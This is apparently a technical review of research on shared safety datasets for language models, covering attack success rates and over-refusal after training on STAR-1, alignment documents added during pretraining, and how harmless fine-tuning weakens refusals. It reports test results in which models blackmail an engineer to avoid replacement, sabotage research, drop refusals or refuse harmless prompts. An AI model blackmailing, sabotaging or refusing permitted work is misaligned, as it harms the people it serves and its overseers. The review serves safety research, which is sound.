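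Zhang and colleagues compared 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples on the 7-billion-parameter distilled model. The attack success rate was far lower with 1,000 examples than with 100, and over-refusal was slightly higher. Reasoning scores were stable at every dataset size. They concluded that about 1,000 examples are enough.

Adding 100 harmless examples greatly reduced over-refusal. Without them, the researchers' three best kinds of data gave ASRs of 1.3 to 2 per cent, but the model refused up to 54.7 per cent of harmless test prompts. With them, the ASRs rose to between 4 and 7.3 per cent, but over-refusal was only 6.7 to 12 per cent. A developer would nearly always prefer the second result, since a model that refuses half of harmless questions about killing weeds or computer processes is of little use.

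That over-refusal figure is probably too favourable. The 100 harmless training examples came from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and the researchers measured over-refusal on 150 other prompts from the same set, so the model was trained on the kind of prompt used in the test. The same problem affects their comparison with STAR-1, whose 7-billion-parameter model refused 34 per cent of the XSTest prompts, against 6.7 per cent for theirs.

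Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy for over-refusal, which gives a more independent measurement. They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful prompt in STAR-1 as a harmless one with similar wording. For example, a request about breaking into a house became one about a locked spreadsheet. DeepSeek-R1 answered the new prompts, and 915 examples passed the filter. Adding these to STAR-1 made the numbers of harmless and harmful examples almost equal. Averaged over two models, this reduced over-refusal on XSTest from 31 to 22 per cent but raised the ASR from 6 to 9.7 per cent.

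### The cost of one run

Training on a dataset of this size costs very little. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token: two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A thousand examples of 1,000 tokens each contain a million tokens, and five passes through them make five million. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the total is

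6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁶) = 2.1 × 10¹⁷ operations

A modern GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about nine minutes. Wang and colleagues needed 45 minutes on eight older A5000 GPUs for their 8-billion-parameter model. That is six GPU-hours, which cost a few dollars to rent.

Making the examples takes more work. Wang and colleagues kept one in every 41 answers they generated. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents take turns criticising and extending each answer, which took about 35 seconds per prompt on four A100 GPUs. At that rate, 1,000 prompts take almost ten hours. Somebody also has to write the policies first, and a reviewer who spent three minutes on each of 1,000 finished examples would need 50 hours.

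Evaluation also takes more compute than training. Wang and colleagues' reasoning tests contain about 13,000 questions. Assuming a model writes 3,000 tokens per question, it produces about 39 million tokens in total. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so one round of tests needs about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, more than twice as many as the training run. The tester has to run one round before training and another after it, and repeat the second whenever the data changes. Safety tests also require a grader, and attacks such as PAIR require another model to write the prompts.

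Applying shared data to another model therefore requires little besides testing. A developer can skip the testing only if there is good evidence that the data works on models in general.

### Whether the results carry over to other models

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, found that training on STAR-1 improved one model's safety much more than another's. They tested the models on AttaQ, a collection of harmful questions, using an automatic grader that scores responses from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. The training raised the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model from 0.37 to 0.76. Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, a small IBM model, started well ahead of the DeepSeek model but finished behind it because its score rose by only 0.02.

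Jia and colleagues attribute this to the origin of the data. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers in STAR-1, and the distilled model had already trained on R1's writing. To check, they measured how predictable the text was to each model. For every example, they took the 60 per cent of tokens with the lowest probability under the model and averaged −log p over them, where p is that probability. The distilled model had the lower averages, so the text was more familiar to it. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the models also differ in architecture, earlier training and initial safety.

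The difference in starting scores suggests a ceiling effect, in which a model that is already fairly safe has less room to improve. Kumarage and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind when they trained two models on the same data and tested them on harmful prompts from real conversations. The ASR fell from 69 to 14 per cent for a Mistral model without safety training, but only from 4.5 to 3.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already safe. On jailbreaks, where the same Qwen model had more room to improve, its ASR fell from 27 to 5 per cent.

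A better comparison uses models with similar starting ASRs. In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled model and Qwen3-14B on STAR-1. On six jailbreak tests, the two began with average ASRs of 78 and 79 per cent. Training reduced the average to 43 per cent for the distilled model and 38 per cent for Qwen3, so the model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's writing improved slightly less. On plain harmful requests, training lowered ASR by 38 points for the distilled model, which started at 40 per cent, and by 6 points for Qwen3, which started at 6 per cent. Starting ASR explains these results much better than the origin of the data does.

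A high starting score does not fully explain Granite's small gain. Granite gained 0.02 and finished below 0.76, so it started below about 0.74, which left plenty of room to improve on a scale that goes up to 1. An ordinary Qwen2.5 instruct model scored around 0.9 in several AttaQ categories, so higher scores are possible. The distilled model closed 62 per cent of the gap between its starting score and 1, while Granite closed at most 8 per cent. STAR-1 may also contain some AttaQ questions, because AttaQ was one of its 18 sources and Wang and colleagues did not use it as a test, but any overlap should have helped Granite too.

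Granite has an unusual architecture that combines the standard transformer design with another called Mamba, while both of Wu and colleagues' models descend from Qwen. So STAR-1 seems to work on a range of Qwen and Llama models if they have room to improve. It may work poorly on models that are built or trained very differently, but one Granite model is not enough to tell.

### Two datasets that did worse

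Jia and colleagues also tried SafeChain and R2D-R1, two other safety datasets with reasoning traces. SafeChain has 40,000 examples, and R2D-R1 comes from a project that trained models on pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning. The table compares them with STAR-1 on the 7-billion-parameter distilled model and on Qwen3-8B. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break regulations or company policies, so a higher score is safer there as well. The last row gives the results of reinforcement learning on STAR-1's prompts.

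| Training | Distilled 7B: AttaQ | Distilled 7B: AIR-Bench | Distilled 7B: AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B: AttaQ | Qwen3-8B: AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B: AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2 |
| SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 42.6 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 67.6 |
| R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 39.6 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 60.1 |
| STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2 |

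SafeChain left the distilled model's safety unchanged and made Qwen3-8B considerably less safe. Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen3-14B became less safe after training on SafeChain, with its ASR on plain requests rising from 6 to 23 per cent. R2D-R1 made the distilled model safer but lowered its score by almost seven points on AIME 2024 and five on another maths test. It improved Qwen3-8B's safety score by 0.02 or 0.03, but the model lost 14 points on AIME 2024 and nearly eight on a test of graduate-level science.

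Jia and colleagues suspect that SafeChain's makers filtered it less strictly. This would explain the harm to Qwen3, because a model that imitates answers less safe than its own becomes less safe. Kumarage and colleagues found a clear case of this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the original safe answers from BeaverTails and a general dataset. Its ASR on prompts from real conversations rose from 4.5 to 41 per cent. Training on their own carefully reasoned answers avoided this rise, but the model's score on a general-knowledge test still fell from 76 to 61. Shared data can therefore harm a model that did not need it, and a developer would not find out without testing.

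Studies of the same dataset also disagree. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SafeChain cut the ASR of the 7-billion-parameter distilled model from 55 to 29 per cent, but Jia and colleagues found no improvement in that model. The two groups used different tests and graders, and Jia and colleagues made only one pass through the data because longer training damaged the model's reasoning. A single group's result is weak evidence that a dataset works, particularly if that group made the dataset or a rival to it.

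### Sharing prompts and graders instead of answers

Jia and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning on STAR-1's prompts, without its answers. Each model wrote its own responses, so it didn't have to imitate DeepSeek-R1's style. A publicly available reward model scored the reasoning trace along with the answer.

This gave the best safety scores on both models in the table. Compared with fine-tuning on STAR-1's answers, it added 0.02 or 0.03 on AttaQ and 0.07 on AIR-Bench, and slightly improved the maths scores. Granite's gain was still small, at just over 0.05, compared with 0.02 from the finished answers. Jia and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, and AIR-Bench rewards refusals, so a model that had simply become quicker to refuse everything would also have scored well. They tested no model above 8 billion parameters and used no targeted attacks.

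A model can write its own examples for supervised fine-tuning, which is faster and easier to run than reinforcement learning. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, steer the target model towards refusing, use a guard model to discard unsafe responses, and fine-tune the target on the rest. On the very small Qwen3-0.6B, this gave better safety than reinforcement learning, with similar reasoning scores, in about a seventh of the time. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a compromise in which the developer rewrites an existing safety dataset in the target model's style. In its experiments, models lost more reasoning ability the more the training data differed from their own writing.

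Even a model with poor safeguards can usually write good safety examples if it is given the rules. When Wu and colleagues put their safety rules in Qwen3-14B's prompt, its average ASR on the six jailbreak tests dropped from 79 to 16 per cent without any training. They then fine-tuned the model on responses it had written under the rules, and its ASR without the rules in the prompt was 13 per cent. Their full method, which repeats this process and also trains the model to correct flawed reasoning, lowered the ASR to 6 per cent. Training the same model on STAR-1 had lowered it only to 38 per cent. The comparison favours Wu and colleagues' data because they used 5,000 jailbreak prompts, five times the number of examples in STAR-1.

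These results suggest that prompts, policies and graders transfer better between models than finished answers do. A group planning a shared dataset could publish harmful and harmless prompts, the rules for answering them and a tested grader, and let each developer generate the answers. NVIDIA's recipe worked much like this. The group would still want to include finished answers for developers who cannot generate their own.

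This arrangement makes the grader more important. The guard model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment missed weak vacillation, and if twenty developers relied on it, all twenty could end up with the same weakness. The shared rules would have to include warnings about known problems like this, and someone would have to keep checking samples of the generated answers by hand.

### A test for portability

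None of these experiments was designed to distinguish the effect of a poor fit between data and model from that of a good starting score. A better test would use at least four separately pretrained model families, with one version of each that has had good safety training and one that has had little. The families should include that of the model that wrote the answers and one with an unusual architecture, such as Granite. Comparing the two versions within a family would show the effect of the starting point, and comparing models from different families with similar starting ASRs would show the effect of their origin. At least one model should be large and current, since none of the groups above trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

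The tester would compare four versions of every model:

- the model as released
- the model after fine-tuning on an equal number of general examples, to show what fine-tuning does by itself
- the model after fine-tuning on the shared answers
- the model after fine-tuning on its own answers to the shared prompts, filtered with the shared grader

The data and training settings must be the same for every model, because a dataset that needs adjusting each time saves little work. One important setting is the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. Zhang and colleagues got their best results with a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, while a rate twenty times higher made the model both less safe and worse at reasoning. Each training run should be repeated about three times, since results vary by chance.

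| Measure | Test material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on plain requests | at least 500 prompts from sources that the dataset did not use | falls by at least half if it started above 10%; otherwise does not rise |
| ASR on jailbreaks | several kinds, including a persistent attack such as PAIR | the same |
| Over-refusal | at least 500 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, also from unused sources | rises by no more than 5 points |
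| Usefulness | several thousand questions on maths, coding, science and following instructions | falls by no more than 2 points in any subject |

The pass marks depend on judgement, and a hospital might choose different ones from a games company. Requiring the ASR to fall by half, rather than by a fixed number of points, is fairer to models that start at different levels. Larger samples reduce the effect of chance on the results. With 500 prompts and a true ASR of 10 per cent, the measured figure will usually be within 2.6 points of the true one. With the 30 questions of AIME 2024 and a true score of 50 per cent, the margin is 18 points. For reasoning models, the grader should check the trace as well as the answer. Using two different graders and having people check a sample would help catch disagreements like the one over SafeChain.

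A dataset would count as portable if it passed all four tests on every model. Average results across models are not enough, because a large gain on one model can hide a loss on another, and the developers who most need shared data are the least likely to check for such losses. A dataset that passes only within one model family could still be published for that family.

On the published figures, STAR-1 would not pass. It cut the attack success rate on plain requests by well over half for both of Wu and colleagues' models. On jailbreaks, it cut the rate by at least half for Qwen3-14B but by slightly less than half for the distilled model. Over-refusal is the bigger obstacle. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model refused about 1 per cent of harmless prompts before training on STAR-1 and 34 per cent afterwards, while the 32-billion-parameter model went from 2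 per cent to 12. Adding the 915 harmless examples helps but would probably not bring the increase under five percentage points, so a successor to STAR-1 would need more or better harmless prompts before it was worth testing on a wider range of models.

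## Adding alignment documents during pretraining

Developers use STAR-1 and similar datasets to teach a finished model how to answer. They can also add alignment data earlier, during pretraining or midtraining, as news articles, lecture transcripts and stories in which AI systems behave well. These documents mostly address the AI's own conduct rather than harmful requests from users. Researchers use the term misalignment for misconduct by the AI itself, such as lying to its developers or resisting being switched off.

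### Why reading about AI might matter

A base model learns to continue text by training on documents that contain a great deal about AI, including descriptions of films about murderous computers and research papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. Suppose a text begins "You are an AI assistant" and describes a chance to avoid shutdown. The model predicts what the AI would do next, based partly on its training documents. If the AIs in those documents usually misbehave, the model is likely to predict misbehaviour. The researcher Alex Turner described this hypothesis, called self-fulfilling misalignment, in a March 2025 essay.

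Post-training is meant to replace these expectations, but Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic suggest in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that a model falls back on them in situations its safety training did not cover. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in an invented scenario where an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the hypothesis, because Anthropic's safety training is about an assistant called Claude, but a new name could also change the model's behaviour for other reasons.

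### Training models from scratch on different accounts of AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using 500 billion tokens of web text for pretraining and 50 billion tokens for midtraining, and varied only the material about AI. The first model trained on the unchanged text. For the second, a keyword filter removed most documents about AI, which cut the pretraining text by 9.3 per cent. The other two trained on the unchanged text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and misbehaving for the other.

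The team measured misalignment with 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. The misalignment rate is the share of questions for which the model picks the misaligned action, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

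Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts and 1,503 from a textbook. The team generated its synthetic documents from the article and podcast questions, with about 2,800 examples of good behavior for each question. It wrote none for the textbook questions, so these test whether the effect spreads to new situations.

All the models then had the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by preference training. The table gives their misalignment rates. The last two columns use the article questions, first without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and then with one telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

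| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Misalignment documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Alignment documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| Alignment documents in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 14% |
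| Alignment documents after midtraining | 1% | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Alignment documents had a large effect on the base model, including on the textbook questions, and much of that effect remained after post-training. Adding documents also worked better than filtering, which is convenient for a shared resource because adding a folder of documents is easier than cleaning an entire training corpus.

The evidence that bad examples cause harm is more mixed. The model trained on misalignment documents throughout was no worse than guessing, and after post-training it did better than the model trained without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. But adding the misalignment documents only at the end of training raised the base model's rate to 67 or 74 per cent, depending on the stage. After post-training, those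 models were still about ten points worse than the unchanged model.

The team concluded that adding alignment documents in the last tenth of base-model training gives most of the benefit. Adding them only in midtraining gave about four-fifths of the improvement from using them throughout when the system prompt was present, and about half when it was absent. A short extra stage after midtraining, using a billion tokens split evenly between alignment documents and repeated midtraining data, gave at least nine-tenths of the improvement with or without the prompt. A developer could therefore start from an existing base model.

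These figures come from multiple-choice questions in which the better answer is usually obvious to a capable model. Ai2's Olmo 3, a stronger model of about the same size, had a misalignment rate of 15 per cent without a system prompt and 13 per cent with one, even though Tice and colleagues added nothing to its training. A developer that already does thorough post-training may therefore gain much less than the table suggests.

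The documents slightly reduced general ability. The average score on seven tests fell from 49 per cent to 45 for the model trained on them throughout, and to 47 when they were added late. Some individual scores fell further, by 11 points on each of two reasoning tests for the model trained on them throughout, and by 6 on a general knowledge test for both late versions. The team had the resources for only one training run per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

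The finished models' misalignment rates stayed about the same after the team fine-tuned them on another 728 million tokens of harmless data, made up of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. But this was also true of the models trained without alignment documents, so the test doesn't show that the documents made good behaviour more durable. The team also did not measure whether the models still refused harmful requests.

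Fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, by contrast, led all four main models, including the one trained on alignment documents, to give extreme answers to unrelated questions. The data consisted of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model trained on alignment documents recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

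The team released its models, questions, filtered training text and about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents, some about good behaviour and some about bad. Anyone using the collection to improve a model has to select the documents about good behaviour. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote some of the documents, so those providers' terms may apply.

### Whether the effect reaches chat and agents

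Two months later, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the released documents on a much more capable model. The researchers made three versions of a base model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained the first on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI (roughly 340 million tokens), the second on the same number of documents about misbehaving AI, and the third on neither. All three then had reasoning training on maths, coding and similar tasks. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

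On the original study's multiple-choice questions, the versions ranked as expected, and the well-behaved documents gave the best results. The differences were smaller than before, and smaller on the textbook questions than on the article questions.

The order disappeared in more realistic tests. In seven chat evaluations, on topics such as deceiving users and removing safety checks, the versions trained on good and bad examples usually scored about the same. The good examples gave better results in a blackmail scenario, but the bad examples did so on a test of concern for human well-being. Both versions did at least as well as the one with no extra documents. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of document may help by making alignment more prominent to the model. In tests of agents, which carry out tasks with tools, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

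This is a serious result for anyone hoping to reuse the documents, because developers care about what models do in conversations and tasks. But it does not rule out the general approach, because OpenAI tried only one collection, added it at only one stage, and notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

Anthropic has had better results with different documents. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic texts about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. Together, these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19 in a test where an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement, though neither the constitution nor the stories were about that scenario. The constitution documents also improved results on broader alignment tests, and the improvement remained after reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used these methods for every production Claude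 model since Opus 4.5, though it combines them with other safety training and evaluates the results itself.

The two companies' experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Anthropic's documents explain the reasons for good behaviour and describe one particular assistant, while those OpenAI used show many different AIs in scenarios taken from test questions. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. The documents may work mainly by making later safety training more effective. If so, they would be of little use to a developer that does no safety training.

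Stories don't always help, however. Tice and colleagues tried rewriting classic fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, to include a kind AI companion, but this worked much less well than their scenario documents. They point out that most of the words in a novel describe plot and scenery. Kutasov and colleagues wrote stories that narrate the AI's reasons for its decisions, but they aren't sure which feature made the difference.

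Later training can also easily override the documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow a fairness charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the fair choice was later not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for a model trained on unrelated documents.

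Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut the rate from 90 per cent to 13 per cent. Using a billion tokens of documents raised it only to 17 per cent. In conversation, the altered model still described the charter correctly and endorsed it about as often as before, so a tester who only asked about its values would have missed the change. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on company records could easily include a few such examples without noticing.

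The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on demonstrations of five of the charter's seven rules. For the other two, which appeared only in the documents, GLM-4.5-Air made the right choice 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without the documents. A smaller Gemma model improved only from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains were smaller still when the documents described those two rules without worked examples.

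### Rewriting harmful web pages

Pretraining data can also target harmful requests. For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite the milder ones with explanations and context. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, has about 100 billion tokens. The team turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request (RefuseWeb), and then turned those dialogues into articles on ethics (Moral Education). All three datasets are public.

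The team also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text. This allows a safer method of generating answers, called SafeBeam. At each step, SafeBeam generates several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the warning tag, and picks from the rest by ordinary probability.

The table shows the ASR of three versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The test prompts for the base models differed from those for the later versions, so the first row is not directly comparable with the others.

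| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction and safety training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After further fine-tuning on maths | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

Part of the paper's headline drop, from 38.8 to 8.3 per cent, depends on SafeBeam. Anyone running an open-weight model can generate text another way, so the 23.0 per cent figure without SafeBeam is the better guide to what the training data achieves. That is still a substantial improvement, particularly since every version had the same ordinary safety training, including WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix.

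Maini and colleagues also measured how much each dataset contributed. After the maths fine-tuning, a model pretrained only on the safest pages had an ASR of 43.8 per cent, worse than a model pretrained on all the raw text. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the ASR to 33.6 per cent, then adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1 and adding the ethics articles to 23.0. The refusals therefore accounted for much of the gain even at this stage.

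In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) later used the same data and found no single best time to introduce it. They began adding it after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of 600 billion training tokens. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20 or 60 per cent usually gave the safest base and instruct models. After fine-tuning on maths, starting at 0 or 20 per cent was better, and SafeBeam worked best when the data was included from the beginning. The two research teams overlap heavily, so this is not an independent check on the datasets.

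Few other developers seem to have tried this approach publicly. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, June 2026) describes SafeLM, the model from the 2025 project, as the only publicly available safety-pretrained model. The paper proposes having a small guard model insert a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after about every hundred words of pretraining text. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way resisted jailbreaks better than SafeLM. A group could share such a labelling tool instead of a huge dataset, but each developer would have to run it over its own corpus.

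### Who can use the documents, and at what cost

Companies that pretrain their own models can use this data directly, as can teams that do their own post-training on a published base model. A hospital that fine-tunes an instruct model can't, because training that model on raw documents would teach it to continue text instead of answering questions. The hospital would then probably have to repeat some of the post-training, usually without the original developer's data or methods.

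Such users benefit mainly when the original developer has used the documents, because every derivative starts from the developer's weights. The best argument for funding the work is that one company's decision could improve thousands of derivatives whose makers have never heard of the dataset. As with any shared dataset, though, the minimum level of safety across models rises only if the least careful developers adopt it.

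There may be a way around the developer if both the base and instruct versions are public. Baines and colleagues trained a base model on documents and added the resulting weight changes to the instruct version:

W_new = W_instruct + (W_trained base − W_base)

They tried this on a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, it chose the fair crew in 40 per cent of conflicts, compared with 20 per cent for a control model. When they used reinforcement learning without reasoning instead of supervised fine-tuning, the difference was only 8 percentage points. The experiment covered only shipping rules, so it is not known whether the method would carry over good behaviour in general.

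The documents themselves are cheap. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 to generate a billion tokens. Their extra stage after midtraining required about

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is roughly 200 times as much as training a similar model on 1,000 STAR-1-style examples, but it would still take about 29 GPU-hours, or $50 at the team's price of $1.75 an hour. Repeating the team's simple post-training would add a few hundred dollars. Training a model of this size on all of SafeWeb would take about 2,900 GPU-hours and cost $5,000, compared with about $35,000 for one of the team's complete runs from scratch. For a large reasoning model, the main expense would be repeating its post-training, which is far more elaborate than the team's.

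Small fine-tuning sets can achieve some of the same aims without adding documents during pretraining. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that mixing 50 STAR-1 examples into the training of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave it a low attack success rate without reducing its reasoning ability. To reduce misalignment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises people facing ethical dilemmas. Its average rate of misconduct in three scenarios, including blackmail, fell from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent, even though only users faced dilemmas in the training data. A group with a limited budget should therefore write conversations like these first, because anyone who can fine-tune a model can use them. It should offer the pretraining documents as an extra for developers who train base models.

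## Keeping safety through ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a safe model on harmless data can make it answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular public datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly, which consist of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Both models then complied with more of the team's 330 harmful requests. A developer could easily miss the change, because the model still gets better at the task it was fine-tuned for.

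Some harmless datasets weaken refusals much more than others. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, mostly with LoRA and 1,600 examples each. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Alpaca had this effect in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, with a median rise of 22 points. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered a request for bank-robbery instructions with a numbered plan after training on Alpaca, but still refused after training on maths problems. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after the maths training. A hospital that fine-tunes on exam questions is therefore less likely to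 weaken refusals than one that uses general data like Alpaca, but it still has to test the resulting model.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

Safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96 per cent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the base version to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 69 per cent to 2, because text that starts with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions. A model can therefore pass safety tests after learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

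Suppose a model begins its response with a refusal for 98 per cent of harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on thousands of answers that start helping immediately might lower this to 60 per cent. The model would then answer many of the other 40 per cent, even if nothing else about it had changed.

Safety data can be written to affect later parts of an answer. The 2024 paper recommends examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then becomes a refusal, and a shared dataset could easily include some. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead presents preference data in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, this method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. Both methods make models more resistant to attackers who write the start of the answer.

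Fine-tuned models usually still recognise harmful requests. Cao and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied them to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 92 per cent of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38 per cent of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87 per cent in the others.

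The probes show where the model changed but not whether that change weakened its refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by copying activations from a safe model into its fine-tuned version at the point where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's output restored 97 per cent of the safe model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones. This suggests that safety data for fine-tuners mainly has to restore the link between recognising harm and refusing, which should take fewer examples than teaching a model what is harmful.

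New skills can also interfere with refusals because both depend on the same weights. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. The share of harmful requests answered rose from 10 to 20 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13 to 25 per cent for the 7-billion one. In both models, the changes associated with better reasoning pointed slightly away from those associated with refusal. The team did not find this combination of weaker safety and intact reasoning in a larger Qwen model or in small Gemma and Ministral models, so the risk depends on the model.

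Zhu and colleagues reduced the damage by penalising changes that moved the two affected models away from refusal. Their method works without safety examples in the training data but requires custom training code.

### When the task data resembles the safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that refusals are less durable when the later task data resembles the original safety data. They trained Llama-2 base models on general conversations plus safety examples, which were made up of 7,774 BeaverTails prompts with answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each later task, they compared the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the task data, the 5,000 least similar and a random 5,000. They treated two examples as similar if a model represents them with similar internal numbers.

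The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered after fine-tuning on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries.

| Original safety data | 7B model, Alpaca | 7B model, SAMSum | 13B model, Alpaca | 13B model, SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 most similar | 44.7% | 39.0% | 52.8% | 80.3% |
| 5,000 at random | 41.3% | 36.7% | 53.3% | 76.3% |
| 5,000 least similar | 39.7% | 35.7% | 48.7% | 70.0% |
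| All 7,774 | 32.3% | 29.7% | 38.0% | 53.3% |

The least similar examples always gave a lower rate than the most similar, by 3 to 10 points, and using the whole set lowered it by a further 6 to 17 points. Users of a shared dataset have different tasks, so examples that are unlike a hospital's notes may closely resemble a law firm's letters. The publisher therefore cannot choose the least similar examples for everyone, but it can make the set large and varied.

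Hsiung and colleagues conclude instead that developers should keep their alignment data private. They argue that an attacker who can see the data could build a fine-tuning set that resembles it. But their results suggest that secrecy would not stop someone who has the weights. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised the harmful rate to at least 64 per cent, whichever safety data the model had started with. Publishing the data also helps honest users, who can compare their task data with the safety data before they train.

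A more serious problem is that models trained on the same shared set might all be vulnerable to the same kinds of task data. The study did not test this, but it found that one kind of harmless data was unusually damaging. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on 100 Alpaca questions that ask for lists raised its harmful rate to 70 per cent, even when its safety training had used all 7,774 examples. Fine-tuning on the 52,000 varied Alpaca examples raised it to only 32 per cent. A publisher should test the set against several narrow, repetitive tasks as well as general ones.

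### How much the measurements vary

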